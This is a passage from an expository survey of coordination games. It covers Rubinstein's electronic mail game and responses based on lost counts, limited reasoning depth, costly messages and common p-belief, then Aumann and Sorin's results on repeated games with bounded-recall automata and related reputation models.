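Dulleck concludes that it matters whether the inattentive player knows the underlying fact. The problem arises only when the merged counts start at zero. If Ben can tell that at least one message has come and loses count after that, he has ruled out state a, and the players can coordinate.

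### Counting in groups

A player might also count roughly throughout, for instance in dozens of messages or by how long the exchange lasted. In one of Dulleck's examples, Ada registers only odd numbers, which groups her counts as 1–2, 3–4 and so on. Ben registers only every fourth number, which groups his as 1–4, 5–8 and so on. When Ada is in her first group, Ben is at 0 in just one of the four possible situations, so she can play B from that group on, and Ben can play B from his first group on.

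It would be easy to conclude that coarser counting always helps, but this fails in a case where both players count in groups of the same size. Suppose Ada groups her counts as 1–3, 4–6 and so on, and Ben also counts in threes. What happens then depends on where his groups begin:

| Ben's groups | Smallest head | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3, 4–6, … | 1 situation in 6, in Ada's group 1–3 | Both can play B from a count of 1 |
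| 2–4, 5–7, … | 3 situations in 6, in every group | Both play A at every count |
| 3–5, 6–8, … | 1 situation in 6, in Ben's group 3–5 | Ben can play B from 3 and Ada from 4 |

In the middle row, each player's groups are offset from the other's by exactly half a group. A player at a possible cutoff again thinks it slightly more likely than not (about 0.508) that the other is in the previous group. B is worth −0.66, slightly worse than in the original game, and the induction works in steps of three.

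An exact halfway split is possible only if the group size, u, is odd. A group of u counts contains 2u situations, so splitting it evenly requires the starting points of Ada's and Ben's groups to be u places apart in the ordered list of situations. Those starting points are always an odd number of places apart, because Ada's count goes up when Ben's confirmation arrives and Ben's goes up when Ada's message arrives. Rubinstein's game is the case u = 1, where the halfway split is the only possible arrangement.

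For all other combinations of units and starting points, Dulleck finds that a coordinating equilibrium exists if L is not too much larger than M. This condition matters when the split is nearly even. If the smallest head contains 21 of 44 situations, its share is 0.477, which exceeds the limit of 0.476 for the running example. So players who both count roughly can be as badly off as players who count exactly. Merging helps when it leaves one player, at his cutoff, with few situations in which the other player has not yet reached his own cutoff.

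### Lapses that happen only some of the time

Ada's counting need not fail in every play of the game. Suppose she merges 17 and 18 with probability η and otherwise counts exactly, and Ben cannot observe which. He plays B from 17. Ada also plays B from 17 if she has merged the two counts, but waits for 18 if she can tell them apart.

When Ben's screen shows 17, B is worth 10 to him if Ada has lost count and −0.55 if she hasn't. He is willing to play it if

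10η − 0.55(1 − η) ≥ 0,

which requires η to be at least about 0.052. A one-in-nineteen chance of a lapse is enough to support coordination at 17 and at every higher count, including in all the plays in which Ada never lapses. Under Dulleck's payoffs the required probability is about 0.105. It depends heavily on how far L exceeds M. If they were equal, Rubinstein's payoffs would require only e/2, or half of one per cent.

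Dulleck then lets lapses begin at any count and become more likely as the count rises, as one would expect of a tired or bored player. His third proposition is that there is then a critical number of messages above which both players choose B. The reasoning for merged pairs is the same as before, with the cutoff at the first count where a lapse is likely enough. But the probability has to rise far enough. If it rose towards 0.02 without ever exceeding it, Ben would never have sufficient reason to play B.

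Long lapses cause a further problem that the proof does not address. Suppose each lapse covers five counts and Ben's cutoff is 17. If Ada's lapse began at 16 or 17, the chance that Ben has not reached his cutoff is at most 0.31, so she plays B. If it began at 14 or 15, that chance is more than one half, so she plays A even when her true count is 17 or 18. Dulleck's calculation of Ben's payoff includes the helpful lapses but treats the harmful ones as if Ada could still count exactly. If all four starting points are equally likely, Ben does better by playing A at 17, however often Ada lapses. The proposition therefore seems to hold for a single possible lapse at a known place and for merged pairs, but for longer lapses it needs another assumption about how quickly they become more likely.

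Ben has to know how likely Ada is to have lost count, but not whether she has. If he thought her count was always exact, he would play A at 17 whatever was on her screen, and Ada, if she knew he thought so, would play A as well. If he thought she had lost count when she had secretly kept it, she could gain a little by playing A at exactly 17. Dulleck assumes that η is common knowledge, but notes that a common belief about it would also be enough. Ben's estimate could therefore be wrong, as long as Ada knows what it is and this is itself common knowledge. So the players can coordinate without common knowledge of the state, but they still need something close to common knowledge of the defect in Ada's counting. A known fault in a machine could meet that requirement quite easily, though a private lapse of attention might not.

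### The equilibrium in which both always play A

Both players choosing A at every count is still an equilibrium under each of these limits. If Ben always plays A, Ada gets −11 from B and at least 0 from A, however her counts are grouped, and the same holds for Ben if Ada always plays A. Merging counts therefore does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

Losing more of the count reduces how much trust the better equilibrium requires. Suppose Ada has merged 17 and 18 and is unsure whether Ben is following the coordinating plan or always plays A. Playing B is worthwhile for her only if she thinks the probability that he plays B is at least 0.524. Under the plan, he plays B with probability 0.746 when she is at one of the merged counts, so she needs to be about 70 per cent confident that he is following it. If she loses count completely from 17 onwards, the plan has him playing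 B with probability 0.99, and about 53 per cent confidence is enough.

Evolutionary models do not settle the matter either, at least in the case Dulleck cites. Schipper (2001) let players reason with either Rubinstein's model or a simplified one in which they stop caring about the exact number once it is large. Both were evolutionarily stable, meaning that a population using one would resist a few newcomers using the other.

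Repairing Ada's counter, however, does determine the outcome. With 17 and 18 merged, the players might each get either about 8.85 or 6. With an exact count, they each get 6, as long as Ada chooses A in state a. The investment bot of Berker and colleagues similarly loses its customer's trust once it can remember the trial, and they show that the lost outcome can be better for everyone by an arbitrarily large factor. In the email game, Ben would expect Ada to play A at exactly 17 because she would be unsure whether he had reached 17 himself. He would not suspect her of wanting to cheat him.

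## Limited reasoning, message costs and approximate common knowledge

Dulleck's players reason perfectly, but one of them cannot tell some message counts apart. Other responses to the email game keep every count exact and instead change how many steps the players reason, what messages cost, or the definition of closeness to common knowledge.

### Players who reason only a few steps

Rubinstein suspected that his result looks paradoxical because game theorists use mathematical induction and people don't. In *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, Strzalecki (2014) models this explanation with level-k types. A level-0 player follows a fixed rule without thinking about the other player. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, and a player at any higher level k best responds to some mixture of the levels below k. Each player above level 0 thinks the other reasons less deeply, so a level-k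 player's reasoning ends after at most k steps.

Suppose level 0 plays B at every count, and each higher level is certain that the other player is exactly one level down. Strzalecki also changes the payoffs in state a, so that B loses L there whatever the other player does. With the running numbers, a level-1 Ben plays A at a count of 0, because state a is almost certain. From a count of 1 he knows that the state is b, expects Ada to play B, and plays B himself. A level-2 Ada expects to meet this Ben. At a count of 1 she thinks he is slightly more likely to be at 0 than at 1, so B is worth −0.55 to her and she plays A. At 2 she is sure that he has reached 1, and she plays B. Continuing in this way gives the following cutoffs:

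| Level | Ada plays B from | Ben plays B from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 33 | 17 | 17 |
| 34 | 18 | 17 |

Each extra level adds one more step of Rubinstein's induction, which raises one player's cutoff by one. If Ada's screen shows 17, she plays A only if she reasons at level 34 or above. Strzalecki proves that, as long as level 0 always plays B, no other beliefs about the lower levels can produce higher cutoffs. In any given population, the share of players who choose B therefore approaches one as the count rises.

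### Beliefs about the other player's depth

There may still be no count at which everyone plays B, because deeper reasoners wait longer. Strzalecki's main theorem is that such a count exists if the players have what he calls nondiverging beliefs. Roughly, players must not become ever more certain, as their level rises, that the other player is just below them. The beliefs behind the table violate this condition, since a level-40 player is certain of facing level 39. The cognitive hierarchy model satisfies it. In that model, all players start from the same distribution of levels in the population and exclude levels at or above their own.

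The amount of doubt required depends on the payoffs. At a possible cutoff, Ben chooses A only if Ada's last message failed and he reasons deeply enough to be waiting for it. Strzalecki sets M = 1 and L = 2, so the probability that the other player reasons that deeply must be below (2 − e)/3, or about two thirds. With M = 10 and L = 11, the limit is about 0.948, so a 5.2 per cent chance that Ben reasons less deeply is enough. For example, if everyone believes that a tenth of the population is at level 0, B is worth at least 0.50 to Ada at a count of 1, however deeply she reasons, and both players choose B from that count onwards.

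That 5.2 per cent is also the smallest chance of a lapse that supports coordination when Ada sometimes merges two counts. The two figures agree because a player at the cutoff cares only about how likely the other is to play B already, not why she would, whether because she has lost count or because she has stopped reasoning.

Strzalecki also considers populations in which some players reason without limit and know how common they are. Everyone can still coordinate at high counts if these players make up less than a third of the population. By the same calculation, the threshold in the running example is about 47.6 per cent. He concludes that coordination depends mainly on players' beliefs about others. A player who could reason further but kept the same beliefs would behave exactly as before.

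The theorem depends more heavily on what level 0 does. If level 0 always plays A, so does everyone else. The same happens if level 0 tosses a coin, a common assumption in this literature, because B's expected payoff against a coin toss is −0.5. The result still holds, however, if level 0 plays A up to some high count and B after that. The theorem therefore explains how a willingness to play B spreads from the simplest players to the others, but it assumes that the simplest players have it.

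Strzalecki's players also misjudge each other. If two level-5 players meet, each thinks the other is at level 4 or below, and they might behave differently if they found out they were wrong. Dulleck's equilibrium with merged counts involves no such mistake, so it can last even if both players understand the situation perfectly, including the defect in Ada's counting.

Takamiya and Tanaka (2006), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality in the electronic mail game*, limit what the players know about each other's rationality instead. Knowledge is mutual to the first order if both players have it, to the second order if both also know that they both have it, and so on. They prove that rational players can coordinate on B only if their mutual knowledge of the payoffs is of a higher order than their mutual knowledge of their rationality. This condition is sufficient only for some systems of beliefs.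 In the email game, each message that arrives raises the order of knowledge about the payoffs by one. If Ada and Ben have mutual knowledge of their rationality to the fifth order, at least six messages have to arrive. If their rationality is common knowledge, no number of messages is enough, as in Rubinstein's theorem.

### Paying to send and to listen

In Rubinstein's game, machines exchange messages automatically and at no cost, whereas Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, make communication voluntary and costly. De Jaegher analyses a slightly modified version of their game. At the start, each player chooses the later stages at which to listen, with a small cost for each stage. Sending a message is also costly, and a player can confirm a message only after receiving it.

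Sending and listening are both costly, so a player won't send a message if the other isn't listening, or listen if no message will come. Any length of exchange that both players expect is therefore self-confirming, and it acts as a fixed limit on the number of messages. If Ada and Ben expect up to 33 messages, each waits for all the messages due, and their payoffs are the same as those of players whose machines stop after 33, minus the costs. De Jaegher shows that, if the costs are small enough, there is an equilibrium of this kind for every length the game allows.

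In the running example, the players use confirmations only if listening costs very little. Suppose they expect one message and one confirmation. Ada could refuse to listen for the confirmation and play B whenever the state is b. As with a fixed limit of two messages, the confirmation raises her expected payoff by only about 0.0044. If listening at one stage costs more than this, she won't do it, and the exchange shrinks to a single message. The last confirmation in a longer exchange raises the expected payoff by even less, because the players reach that stage less often. Ben has a much stronger reason to listen for the first message, which raises his expected payoff from 6 to 9.96.

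Binmore and Samuelson find that an evolutionary stability condition eliminates the equilibrium in which players ignore messages, whereas merged counts and shallow reasoning both leave players free to choose A forever. But the condition allows equilibria with longer exchanges as well as the one-message equilibrium. In De Jaegher's version, this is because each of these equilibria is strict, so a newcomer does worse by listening or replying less than everyone else. A population could therefore go on requiring many confirmations even though everyone would prefer one or none.

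The long exchanges become fragile once players can send false acknowledgements, or replies to messages they never received. Suppose Ben receives no first message and sends no reply, but Ada then sends a message confirming his reply. The long equilibrium requires him to play A. But Ada would be unlikely to send a costly message if she planned to play A herself, so he should conclude that the state is b and play B. Ada then has less reason to insist on his reply. De Jaegher shows that when false acknowledgements are possible, equilibria with confirmations of confirmations fail both the standard refinements of Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability.

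However, voluntary communication may not be enough by itself. *Faulty Communication* finds that the coordination failure persists both when messages are timed more realistically and when group members meet publicly but never all at once. It adds that the failure may also persist when players decide strategically whether to communicate.

### Common p-belief

Monderer and Samet (1989) and Morris and Shin keep the players fully rational and question whether many messages bring them close to common knowledge. They measure closeness by common p-belief, which replaces knowledge at every level with belief of at least a given probability. Here p already stands for the prior probability of state b, so we write r for the required probability and call the measure common r-belief.

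Suppose r = 0.6 and one message has arrived, so both screens show 1. Both players are certain that the state is b, so the first level holds. The second level requires Ada to believe with probability at least 0.6 that Ben is certain of it too. She gives this a probability of only 0.4975, because she cannot tell whether her message arrived, so the second level does not hold.

If Ben's confirmation also arrives, Ada's screen shows 2 and the second level holds. The third level fails because Ben, whose screen still shows 1, assigns a probability of only 0.4975 to his confirmation having arrived. Each further message that arrives adds one level, and the next level fails because of the same doubt. When both screens show 17, 33 messages have arrived, 33 levels hold and the 34th fails.

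With r = 0.49, every level of belief would hold, and state b would be common 0.49-belief after a single message. But under Rubinstein's payoffs, B is worth playing only if the other player chooses it with probability at least 0.524. Coordination fails because 0.4975 is slightly below 0.524.

A mediator who informs both players on equal terms, as in Dimitri's *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, can enable them to coordinate with very little communication. Suppose the mediator sends each player one message when the state is b, and each message fails independently with probability 0.01. A player who receives a message thinks the other has received one with probability 0.99, so the expected payoff from B is 9.79. Both players receive their messages and play B in 98 per cent of the plays in state b.

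The players in this arrangement reach only the first level of mutual knowledge. Each knows that the state is b, but neither knows that the other knows. They still coordinate, while players in the email game with 33 levels of mutual knowledge do not. Dimitri concludes that the number of levels matters less than the communication protocol and how its reliability relates to the payoffs.

The same measure applies to the other versions of the game:

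| Version | Highest r at which state b is common r-belief |
|---|---|
| Exact counts, at least one message received | 0.4975 |
| Ada merges 17 and 18, both counts at least 17 | 0.746 |
| Ada loses count completely from 17, both counts at least 17 | 0.99 |
| One message without confirmation, received | 0.99 |
| A mediator informs both, both messages received | 0.99 |

Merging counts therefore helps by creating a common belief that exact counts prevent. At a merged count, Ada gives probability 0.746 to Ben having reached 17. In this respect Dulleck's solution fits the theory of common p-belief well. Strzalecki's players, by contrast, coordinate even though their exact counts leave the level of common belief in state b at 0.4975.

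Common p-belief explains why fully rational players fail, but not why an actual person would play B at 17. Strzalecki objects that later work in this tradition, including a 2006 paper by Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris, defines "almost common knowledge" as far from common knowledge because behaviour differs between the two. He prefers to keep the intuition that many levels of knowledge are close to infinitely many, and to change the theory of behaviour instead.

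Strzalecki also cites a result by Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) that no theory can select only rationalisable strategies, allow both equilibria under full information, and still predict nearly the same behaviour for many levels as for infinitely many. Rationalisable strategies are those that players can justify when their rationality is common knowledge. Strzalecki gives up the restriction to these strategies, while Monderer and Samet give up the intuitive measure of how close many levels are to infinitely many.

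### What people do in the laboratory

Strzalecki summarises an experiment that Camerer described in 2003, in which people played a version of the email game several times with randomly changing partners and a limit on the number of messages. In every repetition, participants chose the risky action more often the more messages they had seen. In the early repetitions, very few chose the safe action, and nobody did after six or more messages. With practice, however, they required more messages before taking the risky action, and eventually more than the limit allowed.

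Behaviour was thus close to Strzalecki's prediction early on and closer to Rubinstein's later. Strzalecki suggests that participants may have revised their beliefs about how deeply others reason, or learned to reason more deeply themselves. The limit on messages makes the later failure to coordinate harder to interpret, because a game with a last message can have an equilibrium in which players coordinate.

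*An experimental study of e-mail games with strategic information transmission* (Kawagoe and Takizawa, 2012) tested several versions of the game, including some with Binmore and Samuelson's changes. In theory, voluntary or costly messages should make players attend more closely to what they receive. The experiment found little evidence of this, and some results suggested the opposite. This is perhaps less surprising than it sounds, because a model in which long and short exchanges are both stable does not predict which one strangers will settle on.

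These results cannot distinguish forgetting from limited reasoning. Both explanations predict that people will play B more often at high counts. In the running example, both require only a 5.2 per cent chance that the other player already plays B at the cutoff. The rising thresholds in Camerer's experiment fit limited reasoning somewhat better, because merged counts would predict that rise only if practice also made people better at counting.

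A better test would show every participant the same messages and vary only the ability to keep count. Each message could appear for a second and then vanish. Every Ben could keep a written tally, but only half the Adas could keep one. The experimenter would tell some of the Bens whether their partner has a tally. Each Ada would report her count before she chooses, to check that lacking a tally causes errors.

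Under Dulleck's explanation, Ben should play B more often when he knows that Ada has no tally, even though his own count is as good as anyone's. If he is told nothing about tallies, he should play the same way whether or not she has one. If shallow reasoning is the whole explanation, removing Ada's tally should not affect either player. Ben's choices are more useful evidence than Ada's, because counting in her head might also leave her with less attention for reasoning. But Ben might assume that a partner without a tally also reasons less deeply, so the experimenter would have to ask him separately what he believes about her.

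The announcement about tallies also has to be public. Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2012), in *You Better Play 7*, show how an experimenter can vary whether advice is common knowledge. Their participants played a coordination game in pairs for thirteen rounds, with random matching and advice to choose the payoff-dominant action. In one treatment, the advice appeared on every monitor, but the participants had no common knowledge that everyone saw the same text. *Best practices in replication* describes a replication that lost the original's common information because participants read the instructions on their own screens instead of hearing them read aloud. A similar mistake in the tally experiment would leave Ada unsure whether Ben knew about her missing tally, and Dulleck's equilibrium depends on her knowing what he believes.

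## Repeated coordination when some opponents have short memories

Suppose Ada and Ben play the High–Low game every day for n days, rather than choosing only once as in the email game, and each sees the other's choice at the end of the day. Matching on High still pays each of them 2, and matching on Low pays 1. Repetition lets them learn from each other, but it doesn't remove the bad equilibrium. If Ben plans to play Low every day whatever Ada does, she can do no better than play Low every day too, and vice versa.

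Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, looked for conditions that would rule out inefficient equilibria in repeated games where the players have common interests. They found that it can be enough for each player to assign a small probability to the other being a machine with a short memory.

### The theorem

The theorem is about two-player common-interest games, in which one payoff pair is better for both players than every other. Two examples are High–Low and the game with a safe action A and a risky action B, where each player gets 10 if both choose B.

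Each player starts by picking a pure strategy, which is a complete plan without any randomising. With a small probability ε, a player's plan is then replaced by an automaton from a fixed list, and the other player is not told whether this has happened. Every automaton on the list reacts only to the other player's last k moves, for some fixed k. This is narrower than bounded recall as defined earlier, which covers whole rounds, including the player's own moves. The list must include every constant automaton, meaning one that takes the same action every day.

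Aumann and Sorin prove that, as ε approaches zero and the game gets longer, pure equilibria exist and all of them give both players payoffs close to the best outcome. The result holds for games of fixed length and for infinite games in which the players discount later payoffs only slightly. It holds for any k, including k = 0, where the only automata are the constant ones.

Only the automata have short memories; Ada and Ben remember every move, and each is nearly certain that the other is rational too. In Dulleck's model, by contrast, one of the actual players loses count. If she does so only some of the time, her lapses must be likely enough for the result to hold, whereas ε, the probability of facing an automaton, has no such minimum.

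### A case with constant automata

Suppose the only possible automata are "always High" and "always Low", and both players plan to play Low every day. Now suppose Ada plays High every day instead. On day 1 Ben plays Low, so she gets nothing. Ben expected a rational Ada to play Low, so he concludes that he faces an automaton. The only automaton that opens with High plays it forever, so his best reply is High from day 2 onwards. Ada therefore earns 2(n − 1), compared with n if she had kept to Low. She gains whenever n is greater than 2, so both players choosing Low every day is not an equilibrium in those games.

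The size of ε hardly matters as long as it is positive. Ben was certain that a rational Ada would play Low, so a single High convinces him that she is an automaton, whether automata are one in a hundred or one in a billion. If ε were exactly zero, Ben would have thought a High from Ada impossible, and Nash equilibrium does not restrict what a player does after an impossible event. He could keep playing Low, and the bad equilibrium would remain.

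Equilibrium payoffs can fall slightly short of the best possible because a short delay can persist. Suppose both players play Low on day 1 and High from then on, which earns each of them 2n − 1 over n days. If Ada opened with High, she would get only 2(n − 1), so she has no reason to switch sooner. Over 100 days, the delay lowers each player's average payoff by 0.01 a day.

The same argument works when the better action is risky. If Ada switches to B when both players have always chosen A, she loses 11 on the first day and then earns 10 a day, so she gains overall in any game of at least three days. If the loss were 1,000, she would gain overall in any game of at least 102 days. Risk dominance, which was decisive in the email game, affects only how long the game must be and how small ε must be. The argument depends on Ben seeing Ada's first B while there is still time to respond.

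### Working out which automaton it is

If the automata can remember a few moves, Ben can tell from a single High that Ada is an automaton, but not which one. It might always play High, or copy his last move from day 2 onwards. He can find out by playing every possible sequence of k moves and noting the reply to each. With two actions, the simplest procedure takes k × 2ᵏ + 1 days, which is 3 days for k = 1, 25 for k = 3 and 10,241 for k = 10. Overlapping the sequences would shorten it considerably. The number of days doesn't grow with n, so in a long enough game the test barely lowers his average daily payoff.

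Aumann and Sorin use this test to show that no pure equilibrium can give the players much less than the best outcome. Suppose one did, and Ada departed from it by imitating "always High". After Ben sees a move he did not expect from a rational Ada, his equilibrium strategy must do at least as well as testing would, on average over the possible automata. Testing would bring him within a fixed total of the best he could earn against each automaton, so his strategy must come within some fixed total of the best against every automaton on the list, including "always High". The best he can earn against "always High" is 2 a day, and only by playing High on nearly every day. Ada would then also earn nearly 2 a day, so she would gain by departing from the supposed equilibrium.

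If "always High" is rare among the possible automata, the fixed total is larger and the game may have to be longer. The last step of the argument depends on common interests, which ensure that Ada's imitation benefits her whenever Ben does well against it. In the remaining equilibria, she already gets nearly 2 a day, so she doesn't need to imitate anything.

A good equilibrium is easy to find in High–Low, since both players can play High every day. Finding one is harder in games where several pairs of actions give the best payoff, because a player may be able to swap one best action for another, losing nothing against a rational opponent and gaining slightly against an automaton. Aumann and Sorin deal with this by choosing the pair of strategies that maximises the sum of the two rational players' expected payoffs and proving that it is an equilibrium.

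### What happens without common interests or constant automata

Aumann and Sorin list six conditions and argue that each is essential. The High–Low example shows why the game must be repeated and why automata must have positive probability. The list of possible automata must also be rich enough, because if "always Low" were the only one on it, a High from Ada would again be impossible, and Ben could ignore it.

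Without common interests, there may be no pure equilibrium. In the battle of the sexes, both players want to match, but each prefers a different match. One match gives Ada 2 and Ben 1, the other gives Ada 1 and Ben 2, and a mismatch gives both nothing. In a long game, each player can imitate an automaton that always plays the action for that player's preferred match, and the other's best reply is to match it. A pure equilibrium would therefore have to give each player nearly 2 a day, but their daily payoffs never add up to more than 3. Aumann and Sorin conjecture, "with some trepidation", that pure equilibria disappear in the same way whenever no single outcome is at least as good for both players as every other.

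### Automata that hold grudges

Aumann and Sorin report an early conjecture that the automata need only be simple, with a limited number of internal states. Their counterexample uses an automaton with just two states, in a game with these payoffs, Ada's first:

| | Ben plays Left | Ben plays Middle | Ben plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada plays Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ada plays Middle | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
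| Ada plays Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The list contains the constant automata and a vindictive one, which plays Top until Ben plays Left, then plays Bottom forever. Suppose both players expect Middle–Middle, which gives them 2 each. Ada could play Top every day, hoping Ben will take her for the automaton that always plays Top and switch to Left, which would give them 3 each.

Ben concludes that Ada is an automaton, but "always Top" and the vindictive automaton behave identically until he plays Left. If he tries Left, he gets 3 that day. After that he gets 3 a day if the automaton is constant and nothing if it is vindictive. If he keeps playing Middle, he gets 1 a day. With many days left, trying Left is worthwhile only if the probability that the automaton is vindictive is below two thirds. If it is higher, Ben keeps playing Middle, and Ada gets 1 a day from playing Top instead of 2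 from playing Middle. She therefore does better playing Middle, so the possibility of a vindictive automaton keeps the players at Middle–Middle even though Ada is almost certainly not one.

A limit on the number of states might let Ben identify the automaton, but the test still wouldn't be safe, because he would learn that the automaton is vindictive only after provoking it. But an automaton that reacts only to his last k moves will treat him as if the test had never happened after k days.

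The recall must cover only the other player's moves. An automaton that also remembered its own last move could punish an offence forever with one day of memory (see the first section), which is enough for the counterexample. Aumann and Sorin describe this wider kind of recall as essentially the same as a finite automaton, which slightly overstates its power. Neither kind of recall allows permanent punishment that starts only after a second offence (Sorin 1992, *Repeated Games with Complete Information*).

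The same problem arises with more than two players, even if each automaton remembers only what the others did. Two automata that each punish whenever the other punished the day before can keep punishing a third player indefinitely.

Sorin's account of the proof suggests that an opponent's willingness to forgive matters more than its short memory. The proof requires that Ben can learn to predict the automaton within a limited time, and that the best long-run payoff he can get from it doesn't depend on what he did earlier. Bounded recall guarantees both, and so does irreducibility, which means that the automaton can get from any state to any other and so can never become stuck in a punishing state. An irreducible automaton might remember an old offence for a very long time, as long as Ben could eventually get it to stop punishing him. Aumann and Sorin also think that the theorem would probably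 still hold if a small proportion of the automata on the list held grudges, but they did not verify this, and they warn that the tolerable proportion might depend on the length of the game. Experiments are needed to find out whether real opponents, including language models, hold grudges over long histories.

### Players who randomise

The theorem covers only pure equilibria, and mixed equilibria, in which players randomise, can be much worse. Aumann and Sorin show this with a game in which Ada chooses Top or Bottom and Ben chooses Left or Right. Both players get 1 from Top–Left and 0 from any other outcome. The only automata are constant, meaning they play the same action in every round.

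In their equilibrium, each player randomises on day 1 with probabilities close to one half. If the result is Top–Left or Bottom–Right, they play Top–Left from then on. If it is Top–Right, Ada keeps playing Top, but Ben keeps playing Right until the game is half over and only then switches to Left. If he switches early, Ada plays Bottom until the end. Bottom–Left works the same way with the roles reversed. So about half the time, they fail to coordinate for half the game, and the average payoff is about 3/4 instead of 1.

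If Ben knew that Ada was the "always Top" automaton, he would switch to Left at once. But a rational Ada also plays Top about half the time, so he learns almost nothing from seeing Top. If ε is 1 per cent and the two constant automata are equally likely, he still puts the chance that she is an automaton at only about 1 per cent. In a pure equilibrium, an unexpected move would have proved that she was one. Similar constructions can give any average payoff between 0 and 1.

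As a remedy, Sorin suggests leaving some chance of an automaton after every history. In this example, Ada carries out her threat only after Ben has moved from Right to Left and she has moved from Top to Bottom. A constant automaton never changes its action, so by then it is common knowledge that both players are rational, and they have no automaton left to imitate. Without such a remedy, the theorem excludes bad equilibria only for players who don't randomise.

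### Tit-for-tat put in by hand

The connection between short memory and cooperation first appeared in a 1978 calculation by Aumann and Kurz, with help from Cave, on the prisoner's dilemma. In that game each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The game was repeated indefinitely, and both players could remember only the other's last move. A strategy then consists of an opening move and a reply to each of two possible moves, so each player has eight strategies. Aumann and Kurz deleted every weakly dominated strategy (one that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse), then did the same with the strategies that remained. This left each player with only tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Aumann and Sorin say that there was no apparent theoretical explanation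 for the result.

Limited memory can also help players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that lasts a known number of rounds, n, for a reason that resembles Dulleck's. Players who can count will defect in the last round, therefore also in the one before, and so on back to the start. Sorin considers players who must use automata with at least two states but fewer than n. Against tit-for-tat, such an automaton cannot count the rounds while cooperating, so it cannot wait until the last round to defect, and tit-for-tat becomes an equilibrium. Neyman (1985) showed that nearly cooperative equilibria exist even for far larger automata, such as those with a million states in a game of 100 rounds. But permanent defection is still an equilibrium.

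*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows how uncertainty about one player can force cooperation for most of a long game. Both players, Ada and Ben, have full memories, but Ben thinks there is a small probability that Ada can only play tit-for-tat. If she ever departs from it, it becomes common knowledge that she is rational, and both defect for the rest of the game. So while many rounds remain, she would rather keep copying his previous move. In every sequential equilibrium (a refinement of Nash equilibrium that requires sensible play after every history), the number of rounds with any defection stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game.

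That limit can be large. Suppose each player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and a lone cooperator −1. With a 1 per cent chance of tit-for-tat, their formula rules out defection while more than 703 rounds remain, at least in equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, but it rises as the probability of tit-for-tat falls. In Aumann and Sorin's theorem, the required length doesn't depend on ε once ε is small, because one surprising move is conclusive. In Kreps and colleagues' model, a rational Ada behaves exactly like the automaton until near the end, so Ben learns nothing by watching her before then.

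Doubts about what others know help sustain cooperation here, whereas in the email game they prevent coordination. Kreps and colleagues show that the players still cooperate if Ben knows that Ada is not a tit-for-tat automaton but she isn't sure that he knows. They also cooperate if she knows that he knows but he isn't sure that she does. Cooperating until near the end remains rational as long as Ada's rationality is not common knowledge.

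The main objection to this model is that its result depends on which automaton the modeller chooses. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) showed that a different choice can support any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the opponent can hold that player to. Aumann and Sorin complain that tit-for-tat is both the input and the output of the theorem. Their own list of automata must include every constant one, good and bad, and may include many others, and the selection comes from the players' best replies. But to allow this wider list, they restrict their theorem to common-interest games. The prisoner's dilemma isn't one, because a lone defector does better than under mutual cooperation, so their theorem doesn't explain the 1978 calculation.

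Kreps and colleagues also tried a less specific assumption, that each player might enjoy cooperating with someone who cooperates. Cooperation then becomes possible but not certain. Two players who both had this preference would be in a coordination game, and each would cooperate only if she expected the other to.

### Reputation and patient opponents

In reputation models, one player may be a commitment type, who takes a fixed action forever, and a rational player can profit from being mistaken for one. Fudenberg and Levine (1989) studied a long-lived player who meets a succession of opponents, each of whom plays only once. According to Manea's summary in *Reputation*, a sufficiently patient long-lived player obtains what she would get by publicly committing to her best action. Aumann and Sorin observe that the automata's memory makes no difference in that setting. A vindictive automaton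 cannot later punish an opponent who plays only once.

Reputation helps a player much less when both players are equally patient. Thomas and Cripps (1997), in *Reputation and Perfection in Repeated Common Interest Games*, show that a player who might be committed to the best action can still get close to the worst payoff her opponent can force on her. Pei (2023), in *Multiple Long-Run Players*, works through their proof for the game in which only Top–Left gives the players a payoff. During a long opening phase, Ben plays Right, and a rational Ada usually plays Top but has some chance each day of playing Bottom. If she gets through the phase without playing Bottom, they play Top–Left forever. If she plays Bottom on a day when Ben has tried Left, both get nothing from then on, and this risk deters him from trying Left.

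Pei's inequalities imply that, when both players are very patient, the construction can hold Ada to an average payoff of v if the initial probability of commitment is below e^(1 − 1/v), where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not the message-loss probability. This bound is about 5 per cent for v = 1/4 and about 0.012 per cent for v = 0.1. The construction can therefore produce a nearly complete failure to coordinate only if Ben initially thinks commitment is very unlikely.

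The failure in this example depends on randomising, as it does in Aumann and Sorin's mixed equilibrium. Long memories do not cause it, because the commitment type has no memory. Pei notes that the failure disappears if Ada might also be a type who randomises over all her actions, presumably because playing Bottom would then no longer prove that she is rational. He also reports Chan's (2000) theorem that, outside two special classes of game, a small chance of a single commitment type guarantees patient players very little. High–Low belongs to neither class, so if only Ada might be committed to High, she could still be left with barely more than 1 a day.

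## Short records of past play: learning and private signals

In Aumann and Sorin's theorem, only the automata have short memories. If Ada and Ben themselves rely on a short record of past play, the effect depends on what they use it for. A short record gives players who are still learning how others behave less evidence, so chance has more influence on what they do. But it can help players who know each other's strategies and see slightly different signals, because a difference between their signals stops affecting their play after a few rounds.

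### Learning from the last few rounds

In fictitious play, each player assumes that the other will choose each action as often as in the past, and picks the best reply. Players with unbounded recall count every past round, while those with bounded recall count only the last k. *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (Sela and Herreiner, 1999) compares the two in games where both players get nothing if they fail to coordinate. Players with unbounded recall almost surely coordinate, both with their own type and with players whose recall is bounded. But any player with bounded recall may fail to coordinate with another of the same type.

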